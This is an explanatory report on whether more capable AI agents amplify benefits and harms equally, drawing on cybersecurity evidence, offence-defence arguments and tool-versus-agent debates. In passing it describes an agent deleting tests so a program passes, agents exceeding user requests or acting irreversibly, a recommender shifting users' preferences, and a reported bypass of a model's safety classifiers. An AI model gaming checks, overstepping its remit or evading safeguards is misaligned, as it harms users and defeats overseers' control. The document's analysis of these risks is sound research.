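# Whether more capable AI agents amplify benefits and harms equally

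## What would it mean for capability to amplify benefits and harms equally?

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions through software or machines, with limited human supervision. An agent can create files, act on websites, run programs and hand parts of a job to other agents. Companies use agents to write and repair software, and attackers use AI to help them break into it. A common claim is that a more capable agent can do proportionally more good and proportionally more harm, so capability is neutral and only how people use it matters.

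If more capable agents amplify benefits and harms equally, policy should concentrate on who uses agents and for what. If harms grow faster than benefits, there may be a level of capability beyond which further gains do more harm than good. If benefits grow faster, holding capability back is itself harmful. The claim is hard to test as stated because "equally" can mean several things, and the people who make the claim seldom say which one they mean.

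### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Capability is distinct from what a developer permits a system to do and what the system is inclined to do. A model that could write malicious code but refuses every request for it still has the capability.

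In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) split capability into breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle, and depth, how good it is within one domain. Their example of depth is AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. They see uses for it both in discovering treatments and in designing harmful biological agents, so it is dual-use. Much broader systems are dual-use too. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems that write working code also help people create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

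Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by giving some participants an AI system and others only a resource such as an internet connection, and comparing the results. The offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war between states, is how easy it is to attack compared with defending against attack, for given actors, aims and levels of investment. When the balance moves towards defenders, attacks require more resources or achieve less.

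Much of the evidence comes from software security, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that actually uses the flaw, for instance to take over the machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the defender does not yet know of, so that the software's maker has had zero days to write a patch. (Some writers use the word a little more loosely, for any flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists.)

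A patch protects only the people who install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a survey of 150 respondents about the computers that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% of organisations applied patches monthly or more often. About half the respondents blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about half worried about stopping the machinery. Attackers, meanwhile, can study a flaw throughout the "patch gap", the interval between its disclosure and widespread patching. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, a job that had taken weeks.

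### The neutral-amplifier claim

The idea that technology amplifies whatever people already intend is older than AI agents. Its best-known advocate, the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, calls it the Law of Amplification. His book *Geek Heresy*, as quoted by the writer Cal Newport, defines the law by comparing technology to a lever on human capacities. Toyama told strategy+business that powerful technologies "will work in exactly the direction we point them in". His evidence came from technology projects with social aims. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that these projects succeeded where the group running them was competent and committed, and failed where it was not, however good the technology.

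The law gives as much reason to doubt optimistic predictions as pessimistic ones. In an essay for Fortune (2015), Toyama applied it to American health care, where vendors had promised that digital tools would bring costs down. He argued that very few people in the system were really trying to reduce costs, so there was little cost-cutting for the tools to amplify.

Technology executives and investors say similar things about AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), dismisses four common fears about AI but accepts a fifth, that it will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He considers this nearly a tautology, since people have used every tool from fire onwards for good and ill. According to Fortune (2023), he responds that AI is also a defensive tool, and that people can, for example,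 counter fake content by building systems that verify real content and real identities. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called AI "a tool and a weapon", but *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he wants humans to stay in control of such machines at all times.

In its strongest form, the claim is that capability has no aims of its own, and that a gain in capability helps everyone equally to achieve the aims they already have. On this view, human intentions set the ratio of good to harm, and greater capability doesn't change it. Anyone who wants a better ratio should therefore work on those intentions, or on the laws and institutions that restrain them, rather than on capability.

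The claim depends mostly on the phrase "to the same degree", which its advocates support least. Toyama's lever comes closest to supporting it, because a lever with a given ratio multiplies every push equally. But people rarely face the same obstacle. An agent that supplies expert skill helps someone who lacks only skill much more than someone held up by a lack of money or laboratory access, or by a factory that cannot stop for repairs. If the typical attacker is short of skill and the typical defender is short of time to install patches, the same agent helps the attacker much more. The reverse could be true in another field, so the question needs evidence.

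Philosophers also dispute whether technology is morally neutral. Sybren Heyndels notes that explicit defences of neutrality are hard to find, with the clear exception of Joseph Pitt's 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Critics are easier to find. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, thinks inventors find the thesis comforting because it seems to absolve them of responsibility. He replies that a gun may need someone to fire it, but its existence makes one kind of killing more likely, and an autonomous weapon does not even need someone to fire it. Ball (2026), in *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*, objects even to the phrase "dual use", because it suggests that we can choose between good and bad effects, when many technologies, such as mobile phones, inherently bring both.

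That dispute is mostly about whether artefacts carry values, and a person could take either side without any view on how fast benefits and harms grow. But Danaher's example of autonomous weapons is relevant to agents. The lever picture depends on a person operating the lever, while an agent carries out many steps without anyone directing each one.

### Four senses of "equally"

At least four claims go under the same word:

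- Shared skill: the ability that serves a beneficial end also serves a harmful one.
- Equal growth in use: as capability rises, beneficial and harmful uses multiply at the same rate.
- Symmetric amplification: expected benefit and expected harm grow by the same factor. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability, and expected benefit works the same way.
- Matched extremes: the best and the worst outcomes that could plausibly happen grow alike.

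Shared skill is the easiest to establish. Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from specific training, and the same improvements made it better at patching vulnerabilities. This is good evidence of shared skill, because it comes from Anthropic, which is best placed to know, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Anthropic observes that most security tools have historically helped defenders more. Corsi and colleagues describe AI as broadly neutral between offence and defence, but they expect attackers often to have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They add that a single system can favour attackers in one domain and defenders in another.

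How a model's skill gets used depends on people, prices and rules. In the framework of Corsi and colleagues, raw capability is one of six elements. The other five are who has access, how easily people can adapt the system, how it spreads, what safeguards surround it, and the social setting. Mythos Preview shows how much these can matter. According to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the model could find flaws in important software and turn them into exploits without expert guidance, and Anthropic responded by giving it to a limited number of companies instead of the general public. A public release would have changed the mix of users but not the model's skill.

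Equal growth in helpful and harmful uses does not guarantee symmetric amplification, because the average effect of each kind of use can grow by a different amount. As an invented example, suppose people put an agent to 1,000 helpful uses, each producing 1 unit of benefit, and 10 harmful uses, each producing 10 units of harm. Expected benefit is 1,000 and expected harm is 100. With a better agent, both kinds of use double, to 2,000 and 20, so counting uses alone would suggest perfect symmetry. But the average helpful use now produces 1.5 units of benefit, while the average harmful use produces 30 units of harm because the new agent can finish attacks that the old one abandoned halfway. Expected benefit therefore triples to 3,000, while expected harm grows sixfold to 600.

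Symmetric amplification can also hold while matched extremes fails. Suppose an agent is certain to bring a benefit of 100 and a harm of 10. Its successor is certain to bring a benefit of 200 and the same harm of 10, but also has a 1% chance of causing a further harm of 1,000. Expected harm is now 20 (10 plus 1% of 1,000), so expected benefit and expected harm have both doubled. The best outcome has doubled as well, but the harm in the worst outcome has risen from 10 to 1,010. Whether that increase should worry anyone beyond its effect on the average depends partly on whether society could recover from the loss.

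Conversely, the largest attack an agent could carry out and the largest benefit it could provide might both grow tenfold, while better safeguards make the attack so much less likely that expected harm falls.

Whether capability amplifies benefits and harms equally is a separate question from the offence-defence balance, which compares attack with protection, although the two are often confused. Most of what people want from agents, such as working software, research and routine office work, is neither attack nor protection. A new agent could shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers and still raise total benefits by a larger factor than total harms. It could also help defenders everywhere and still do damage through its own mistakes.

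### Benefit and harm as curves

Symmetric amplification is the sense most relevant to whether more capability is worth having. The arithmetic below shows why, using invented numbers.

Suppose benefits start at 100 and harms at 10, in some common unit, so the net benefit is 90. If capability rises and both double, the net benefit doubles too, to 180. So when benefits start out larger than harms and both grow by the same factor, more capability always increases the net benefit, however far it rises. The harms still grow, and they may fall on different people from those who benefit. If harms start out larger, more capability makes the total worse, so that a net loss of 90 becomes a net loss of 180 when both double.

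Multiplying benefits and harms by the same factor is different from adding the same amount to each. In the example, doubling adds 100 to benefits and 10 to harms. If greater capability instead added 50 to each, net benefit would stay at 90.

Now suppose benefit grows in proportion to capability, but harm grows with the square of capability. If c is the level of capability and today's level is c = 1, benefit is 100c and harm is 10c². Today's values are still 100 and 10, as before.

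| Capability c | Benefit 100c | Harm 10c² | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 8 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,440 | −240 |

Net benefit is 100c − 10c². Each small increase in capability adds benefit at a constant rate of 100 and harm at a rate of 20c. The two rates are equal at c = 5, where net benefit peaks at 250. Between c = 5 and c = 10, the agent still does more good than harm, but each further increase in capability reduces net benefit. At c = 8, for example, benefits are 800 and harms are 640. Beyond c = 10, net benefit is negative. Comparing total benefit with total harm therefore shows whether the technology has been worth having so far, but not whether the next increase is worth having.

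Whether an asymmetry leads to ruin depends on how much steeper one curve is than the other and where on the curves the world now stands. Harm can be written more generally as 10 times c to the power k. It then overtakes benefit at c = 10 when k is 2, at c = 100 when k is 1.5, and only at c = 10 billion when k is 1.1. In the last case harm does grow faster than benefit, but the difference can be ignored for any practical purpose. If k is below 1, harm grows more slowly than benefit, and the case for capability gets stronger as c rises.

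Benefit and harm can be compared even though capability has no natural unit. Nobody can say what it means for an agent to be exactly twice as capable, and stretching the capability scale would change the shape of both curves, but it would not change the relationship between them. In the example, harm equals benefit squared, divided by 1,000, whatever units one chooses for c, so harm quadruples whenever benefit doubles. Under symmetric amplification, harm would double whenever benefit doubles, which one could in principle check. The harder problem in practice is finding a common unit for benefit and harm, since somebody has to weigh a faster software project against a hospital's locked computers.

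### Where the harm comes from

A single curve for harm combines at least three sources. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is unintended harm caused by a failure, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not want. If an agent is told to make a program pass its tests and does so by deleting the tests, that is misalignment rather than an accident, because the agent competently carried out the wrong action.

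Bengio and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently. They group unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions, treat malicious use as a second category, and add a third, systemic risks, for effects such as job losses that come from widespread use and have no single culprit. Separating accidents from misalignment helps in judging symmetry, because there is no reason to expect extra capability to affect them in the same way. A more competent agent should make fewer mistakes on any given task, though people may respond by giving it bigger tasks. But greater competence is not reassuring when an agent is pursuing an unwanted aim.

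The three kinds of harm can therefore move in different directions without the total showing it. Suppose harm of 10 consists of 6 from accidents, 3 from misuse and 1 from misalignment. A more capable agent halves the accidents to 3 and doubles the misuse to 6, while misalignment rises to 11. Total harm has doubled to 20, and if benefits have also doubled, symmetric amplification holds. But this is a coincidence, and nothing suggests that the next increase in capability will repeat it. The lever argument covers only misuse, because in accidents and misalignment the machine does not go in the direction someone pointed it.

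### Harm compared with what?

Some of the harm that people do with an agent would have happened without it. A criminal who uses an AI system to write a fraudulent email might have written it anyway, or used another system. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the model, so they have to estimate marginal risk, for example with uplift studies. If 20 out of 100 people can complete a dangerous task with only an internet connection, and 25 out of 100 can when they also have an AI system, the system accounts for 5 of the 25 successes.

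Benefits should also be measured against what would have happened without the agent. If programmers would have found and patched a flaw a month later without it, the agent's contribution is one extra month of protection. Counting every benefit of agent use but only the additional harms overstates the ratio of benefits to harms, and doing the reverse understates it.

The amount of harm measured also depends on the baseline. If ten models are released one after another, and each adds 2 units of harm to what its predecessor had made possible, every release looks minor next to the previous one, but together they add 20 units compared with a world without any of them. Both figures are correct, and a developer deciding whether to release one model when equally capable ones are already on the market has reason to use the smaller one. But whether capability amplifies benefits and harms equally is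 a question about the whole series, so the right comparison is with a world in which agents had stayed less capable.

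## How does an agent that acts differ from a tool that informs?

Before agents, most people encountered AI as an information tool, a system that returns information such as text or predictions and leaves any action to a person. The same model can power both an information tool and an agent, so comparing them shows what the ability to act adds.

Suppose an online shop has a customer database full of duplicate entries and dead accounts. An employee can ask an information tool how to clean it. The tool returns an explanation and some commands, and the employee decides which ones to run. With an agent, the employee writes "clean up the customer database", and the agent merges the duplicates and deletes the dead accounts. If the same model is behind both systems, any difference in benefit or harm comes from whether the employee or the agent carries out the work.

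### Four features of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. In their view, a factory robot that runs for days without an operator is autonomous but has no agency, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

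Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. The employee who wants a clean database no longer needs to know how databases work. Leaving the method open also lets the system search more solutions, and Chan and colleagues expect some of them to be more efficient than any a person would have found. Their evidence is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that looked like a mistake. The harm comes from what the employee leaves out. If nobody mentions that accounts with unpaid invoices must stay, the agent may class them as dead. Underspecification also helps a dishonest employee, who can ask the agent to make an embarrassing record disappear without knowing how to hide the deletion.

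Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. An agent that acts directly can clean a shop's database while the staff are asleep, but a wrong command takes effect as soon as the agent issues it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, compares how chatbots and agents can be misused. Chatbots often cause harm through users who act on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

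A goal-directed system acts as if it were built to achieve a particular measurable objective. If the objective is a database with no duplicates, the agent keeps working when its first method fails, which is a large part of its value. But it might also meet the objective by deleting every customer record. An information tool might suggest the same thing, but an employee would have to run the command.

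Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. A safe clean-up involves copying the database, merging duplicates, attaching old orders to the merged accounts, testing the result and only then deleting anything. A system that cannot keep to that order can help with only parts of the job. Planning also carries early mistakes forward. If the agent merges two different customers who are both called Maria Silva, one woman's parcels will later go to the other. Chan and colleagues also describe harms that build up too slowly for anyone to notice at the time. For example, a recommendation system that pursues long-run engagement has an incentive to change what its users want, because that can make them easier to engage.

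All four features increase what a user can achieve, whatever the user wants. An agent also removes a person from the process, and that person affected good and bad uses differently, so the neutral-amplifier claim looks less plausible than it would from those features alone.

### What the person in the middle did

A tool that only informs needs a person to carry out its advice, which slows the work down. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes. While the overseer remains, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Removing the person removes that limit, but some users are freer than others to do so. A bank that removes its reviewers still answers to customers, auditors and courts, so it will probably keep some of the delay, while a thief has no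 such reason to wait. The thief may therefore gain more speed on each job, but honest users have far more jobs to speed up and could still get most of the total gain.

The employee also supplied skill. Instructions are of little use to someone who can't follow them or can't tell why a command failed. An agent can do both for anyone who lacks the skill. A company can advertise for a database engineer, but a criminal has to find an accomplice who will neither cheat him nor inform on him. So an agent that supplies skill probably removes a bigger obstacle for the criminal than for the company. It may remove just as big an obstacle for a small charity that can't afford an engineer.

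A person who reads a command before running it may notice that it is wrong. Losing that check mainly hurts good uses, because a shop wants its database intact and a vandal doesn't. The check also has some value to a thief, who needs precision to go unnoticed. How much anyone loses depends on how good the checking was. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the human players chose most of the moves, and later they still added a good deal by picking among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the other human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill they would need to correct them, like drivers who follow satellite navigation.

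Finally, the employee could refuse. Employees don't refuse to remove duplicate entries, but one whose manager tells her to delete records that a court has requested may say no or tell someone. Losing this safeguard therefore helps bad uses almost exclusively. Developers try to replace it by building refusals into the system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that sort requests, which diverted anything touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the US government suspended foreign access, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic called the method narrow and already known, and restored global access on July 1 after training a classifier that blocked it.

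A manager who wants to destroy evidence has to persuade his employees one by one, whereas a trick that gets past a classifier can work for everyone who learns it. A fix to the classifier also applies to everyone at once. Built-in refusal can therefore be stronger than human refusal while it works, but much weaker when it fails.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. An agent working in a bank account or a hospital can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

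How hard an agent's actions are to reverse depends on what it is working on as well as on the agent itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has companies score an agent separately on its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions, and its "blast radius", the scale of the damage it could do. Authority runs from read-only access, through creating and changing content, to carrying out whole transactions. A high score on any one of the framework's twelve dimensions puts the agent in the top risk tier, even if its other scores are low. An agent that cleans a copy of a shop's database scores much better on reversibility than an equally capable agent that cleans the only version.

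Backups help most against honest mistakes. They can restore records that an agent deleted by accident. They can also restore records that an attacker's agent deleted on purpose, unless it reached the backups too. They don't help once a thief has copied and sold customer details.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied how failures change as systems act more on their own, using 695 incidents from two public databases. In 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each contribution the system made, while in 242 high-autonomy cases the system took the lead. These counts reflect what people reported and don't show which kind of system is riskier. The researchers identified 12 types of failure, such as exceeding the user's request or leaving no time to intervene, and found all 12 in both groups. But the high-autonomy cases included harm to people who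 had never used the agent, and actions that nobody could undo. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's ability to see, stop and undo what a system does depends on how much it does before involving them again, and that the people deploying the system decide how much that is.

Stopping an agent can be difficult even when someone has noticed the problem, because halting it in one place may leave it running in another. Perez had two language models code incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. When someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but did not, they usually lacked the technical means. When the harm came from false or damaging information, they more often lacked legal or institutional means, such as the authority to order a stop.

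### Copies that fail together

Anyone can copy an agent that has the skills of an excellent database engineer, but no one can copy the engineer, so agents make a scarce skill plentiful for honest and dishonest users alike. Agents can also share faults. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one model spreads to every agent built on it, and one bad update could cause many failures at once.

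Suppose 1,000 shops each use an agent that has a 1% chance of deleting the customer database. If the failures are independent, about 10 shops lose their data, and even 50 losses would be extremely unlikely. If every agent has the same fault and the same event triggers it, there is a 99% chance that no shop loses its data and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do on the same night. The expected number of failures is 10 in both cases. But a thousand shops would be competing for the same few outside experts who could help ten shops recover their data, so total harm could rise more than in proportion to the number of failures.

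A shared model also lets the developer correct the fault for every shop once one of them discovers it, which is much quicker than retraining 1,000 engineers. Whether shared errors are worse overall depends on whether the developer finds the fault before something triggers it everywhere.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent that makes few mistakes per step can still be poor at long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37%. With 99.9%, it is about 90%.

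| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 6 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

In each row of the table, the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per step as in the row above and can handle tasks about ten times as long. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but on a 1,000-step task it takes the agent from almost certain failure to succeeding more than a third of the time.

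Greater reliability per step helps an agent complete both good and bad tasks, but it helps equally only if the two kinds of task are about equally long. Suppose a typical helpful task takes 30 steps and a typical harmful one takes 300. When reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, the success rate rises from 74% to 97% for the helpful task and from 5% to 74% for the harmful one. If people attempt each as often as before, completed helpful tasks grow by a factor of 1.3 and completed harmful tasks by a factor of 15. If the helpful tasks are the long ones, the result is reversed. The same improvement can therefore increase helpful and harmful use by very different amounts, with the larger increase going to whichever tasks were previously too long to complete reliably.

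Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands the job on step 3 may get everything after that wrong. Agents can also check their own work. One that is 99% reliable but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes performs like one that is 99.9% reliable. But it can only repair reversible steps, and an attacker who can start again after a failure can manage with a less reliable agent than a shop with one live database can.

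An attack that fails halfway may do little damage, but a half-finished clean-up can leave the shop with a half-merged database. More reliable agents should therefore cause fewer accidents per honest task but succeed at more attacks, so total harm could rise or fall.

Many companies limit the problem by keeping tasks short. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of organisations deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. If each step is 99% reliable, about nine in ten of those runs would contain no mistakes, and the person would have a chance to catch the mistakes in the rest. But involving a person slows the process down again.

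### How much do agents act?

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured the shift from informing to acting by studying the tools developers give to agents. A tool here is a function an agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The study covers 177,436 public tools developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software.

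A language model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or steering a drone. Fourteen experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The shop's agent needs a perception tool to read the database and an action tool to change it. Without the action tool, the agent could only tell the employee what to do.

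Action tools make up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their download share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to control because they are dual-use. A company can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but a browser tool can download malware or a file the user needs, so blocking it removes the benefit along with the harm.

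Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception, with more high-stakes tools than is typical. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures are better evidence of a trend than of exact shares. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, even tools that no agent ever called. Download data exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and the study includes no private tools. It doesn't measure benefit or harm, but it does show that developers increasingly choose tools that act, so removing the person is already having effects in practice.

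### Could AI remain a tool?

If acting creates the new dangers, one response is to build very capable systems that never act. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with advanced AI. He wrote that agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no goal that would give it a reason to trick the driver. Since most software keeps the calculating separate from the acting, Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out the acting even in a system far more intelligent than people. He expected such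 a system to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

One objection is that a tool has to act to collect data. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky answers that the tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. People could then let it skip human review of particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. Another objection is that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replies that this calls for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

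Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The economic one is that people want results, such as arriving at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute. As the system improves, the human who carries out its advice causes a growing share of the delay and errors, so removing that human becomes more valuable. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's essay said he does this routinely. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

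Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next can learn more efficiently than one that passively receives data. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool. But this argument is only about performance, and the ability to act is also what allows an agent to do harm, such as deleting the database. Gwern also notes that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents only by predicting text. That weakens the case that a system must act to become capable, but it also makes it less certain that a system trained only to predict will behave like a tool.

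Two shorter pieces give further reasons why a tool may become an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best way to use its owner's resources may find that the plan should include the tool itself acting as an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that developers want this because their users do.

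The growth in action tools fits Gwern's economic prediction better than Karnofsky's expectation that inform-only tools would be the default. But Karnofsky was right that informing and acting are often separable. A shop can still give its agent read-only access, and it loses mostly speed and convenience.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough separation. One component of its "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system's training would not depend on interacting with the world, so it would not learn to pursue goals there. It could also answer as if it did not exist, so that an election forecast, for example, would not be chosen for its effect on the result.

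Bengio and colleagues see three uses for the system: helping scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. In the shop, it could make the check that the employee used to make, but at machine speed, and stop the agent from deleting accounts with unpaid invoices.

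According to the paper, the proposed system should become both more accurate and safer with more computing power, while current systems tend to become more prone to misalignment and deception. If this is right, capability and harm from misalignment need not grow together. But the paper is a research plan that argues for these properties without demonstrating them in a working system. Removing agency also would not prevent misuse, since an accurate explanation of how to do something dangerous would still be useful to a person willing to do it.

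### Harm without agents

Information tools already do considerable harm. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that the chatbot is not a neutral way of presenting AI. It usually gives one confident answer where a search engine would show several sources, so users see fewer alternatives and have less reason to question what they read. Over time, they may lose the skill and motivation to weigh evidence themselves. Ghosh and colleagues also blame heavy investment in general-purpose chatbots for concentrating economic power and damaging the environment. They would prefer more varied systems, including tools for specific tasks.

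Some of these harms need hardly any action from a person. Anyone can now use plain language to request a fake sexual image of a real woman, and the image is itself the abuse. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market after verified Twitter accounts shared it. Useful information can have large effects too. Gwern points out that when many drivers follow the same navigation app, the app changes the traffic it is supposed to describe and can make it worse for everyone. An information tool with enough users comes close to acting directly, even though a person carries out every step.

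Ghosh and colleagues write about chatbots and do not compare them with agents, so their argument does not establish which does more harm. It does affect the baseline for judging agents, because deskilling, fake images and concentrated economic power would all remain if every agent only gave advice. Only the harm beyond that should be attributed to letting AI act.

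## Does the same skill help attackers and defenders equally?

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, but an attacker then has to turn the flaw into an exploit and avoid getting caught, while a defender has to write a patch, install it and keep everything else running. Lohn (2025) warns in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* against overstating the similarity, since some defensive measures, such as two-factor authentication, are no use in an attack. A model that finds flaws equally well for both sides can therefore still help one more than the other.

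Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how better AI would affect each. He found no single answer to which side AI would help more, but the arguments show what it depends on.

### Attackers know when they have succeeded

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from software security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that every problem in attack is technical and every problem in defence is "political".

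An attacker wants to know whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument that this kind of work has a clear measure of success, such as whether the exploit works or whether the malware "calls home" by contacting its owner from the victim's network. An agent can try something, see the result and try again. Defensive work often gives no such signal. If nobody broke into a company this month, its defences may be good, or nobody may have tried.

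This is truer of some kinds of defensive work than others. A defender who has a working exploit can check a patch by running the exploit again, and can run the software's usual tests to see whether anything else broke. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, when it was using Claude Mythos Preview, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

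Happe and colleagues also describe what happens when the signal is poor. The makers of cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported flaws in it. Historically, about 15% of reports were valid, but in 2025 only 5% were, as people sent in AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. A model could write such a report in seconds, while an expert might need hours to reject it. The project stopped paying in early 2026. Since then, better models have made AI-assisted reports much more useful, but the maintainers still spend hours a day reading good ones.

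### Defenders can break what they are protecting

Defenders work on live systems, so their mistakes can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, whereas an attacker's mistake usually just means the attack fails. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down a company's remote-access network and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. To some board members, he writes, a botched defence that shut down the company's IT would look much like a successful attack. Lohn cites a real case from 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines.

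Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, highlights Chismon's point that defence is "a cost of doing business" that competes with everything else a company does, while attack is the attacker's whole job. A company that buys an AI security product still has to find the money to replace an old server and persuade someone to stop the machines for an update.

Chismon offers defenders five criteria for judging how risky a piece of automation is: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An agent that only summarises reports of new threats for a human analyst does well on all five, and he suggests starting with tasks like that. An agent that can change firewall rules throughout a hospital does much worse. It reaches many machines, a wrong rule could do serious harm, and doctors depend on some of those machines to treat patients. Nobody can fully predict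 which rules it will change. The hospital could restore the old rules, but not recover the lost time.

A criminal's agent might do just as badly on these criteria, but the criminal has less reason to care, because the systems at risk belong to someone else. Spies and armed forces are more constrained. Lohn notes that a state whose attack goes further than intended risks retaliation, so it may hesitate to let an unreliable agent act alone.

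The best reply to Chismon is that some "political" delays have technical causes. Administrators often postpone an update because they don't know what it will break, and an AI agent could test it first. Lohn expects this testing to help defenders more than writing patches faster, since installing a patch has usually taken much longer than writing it. Organisations can also change their procedures, for example by approving new versions of a product in advance. Heaton points out that a director can approve time for patching in an afternoon. But a more capable agent won't by itself make the director do so, and Lohn accepts that where approval is the slowest step, faster AI helps attackers more.

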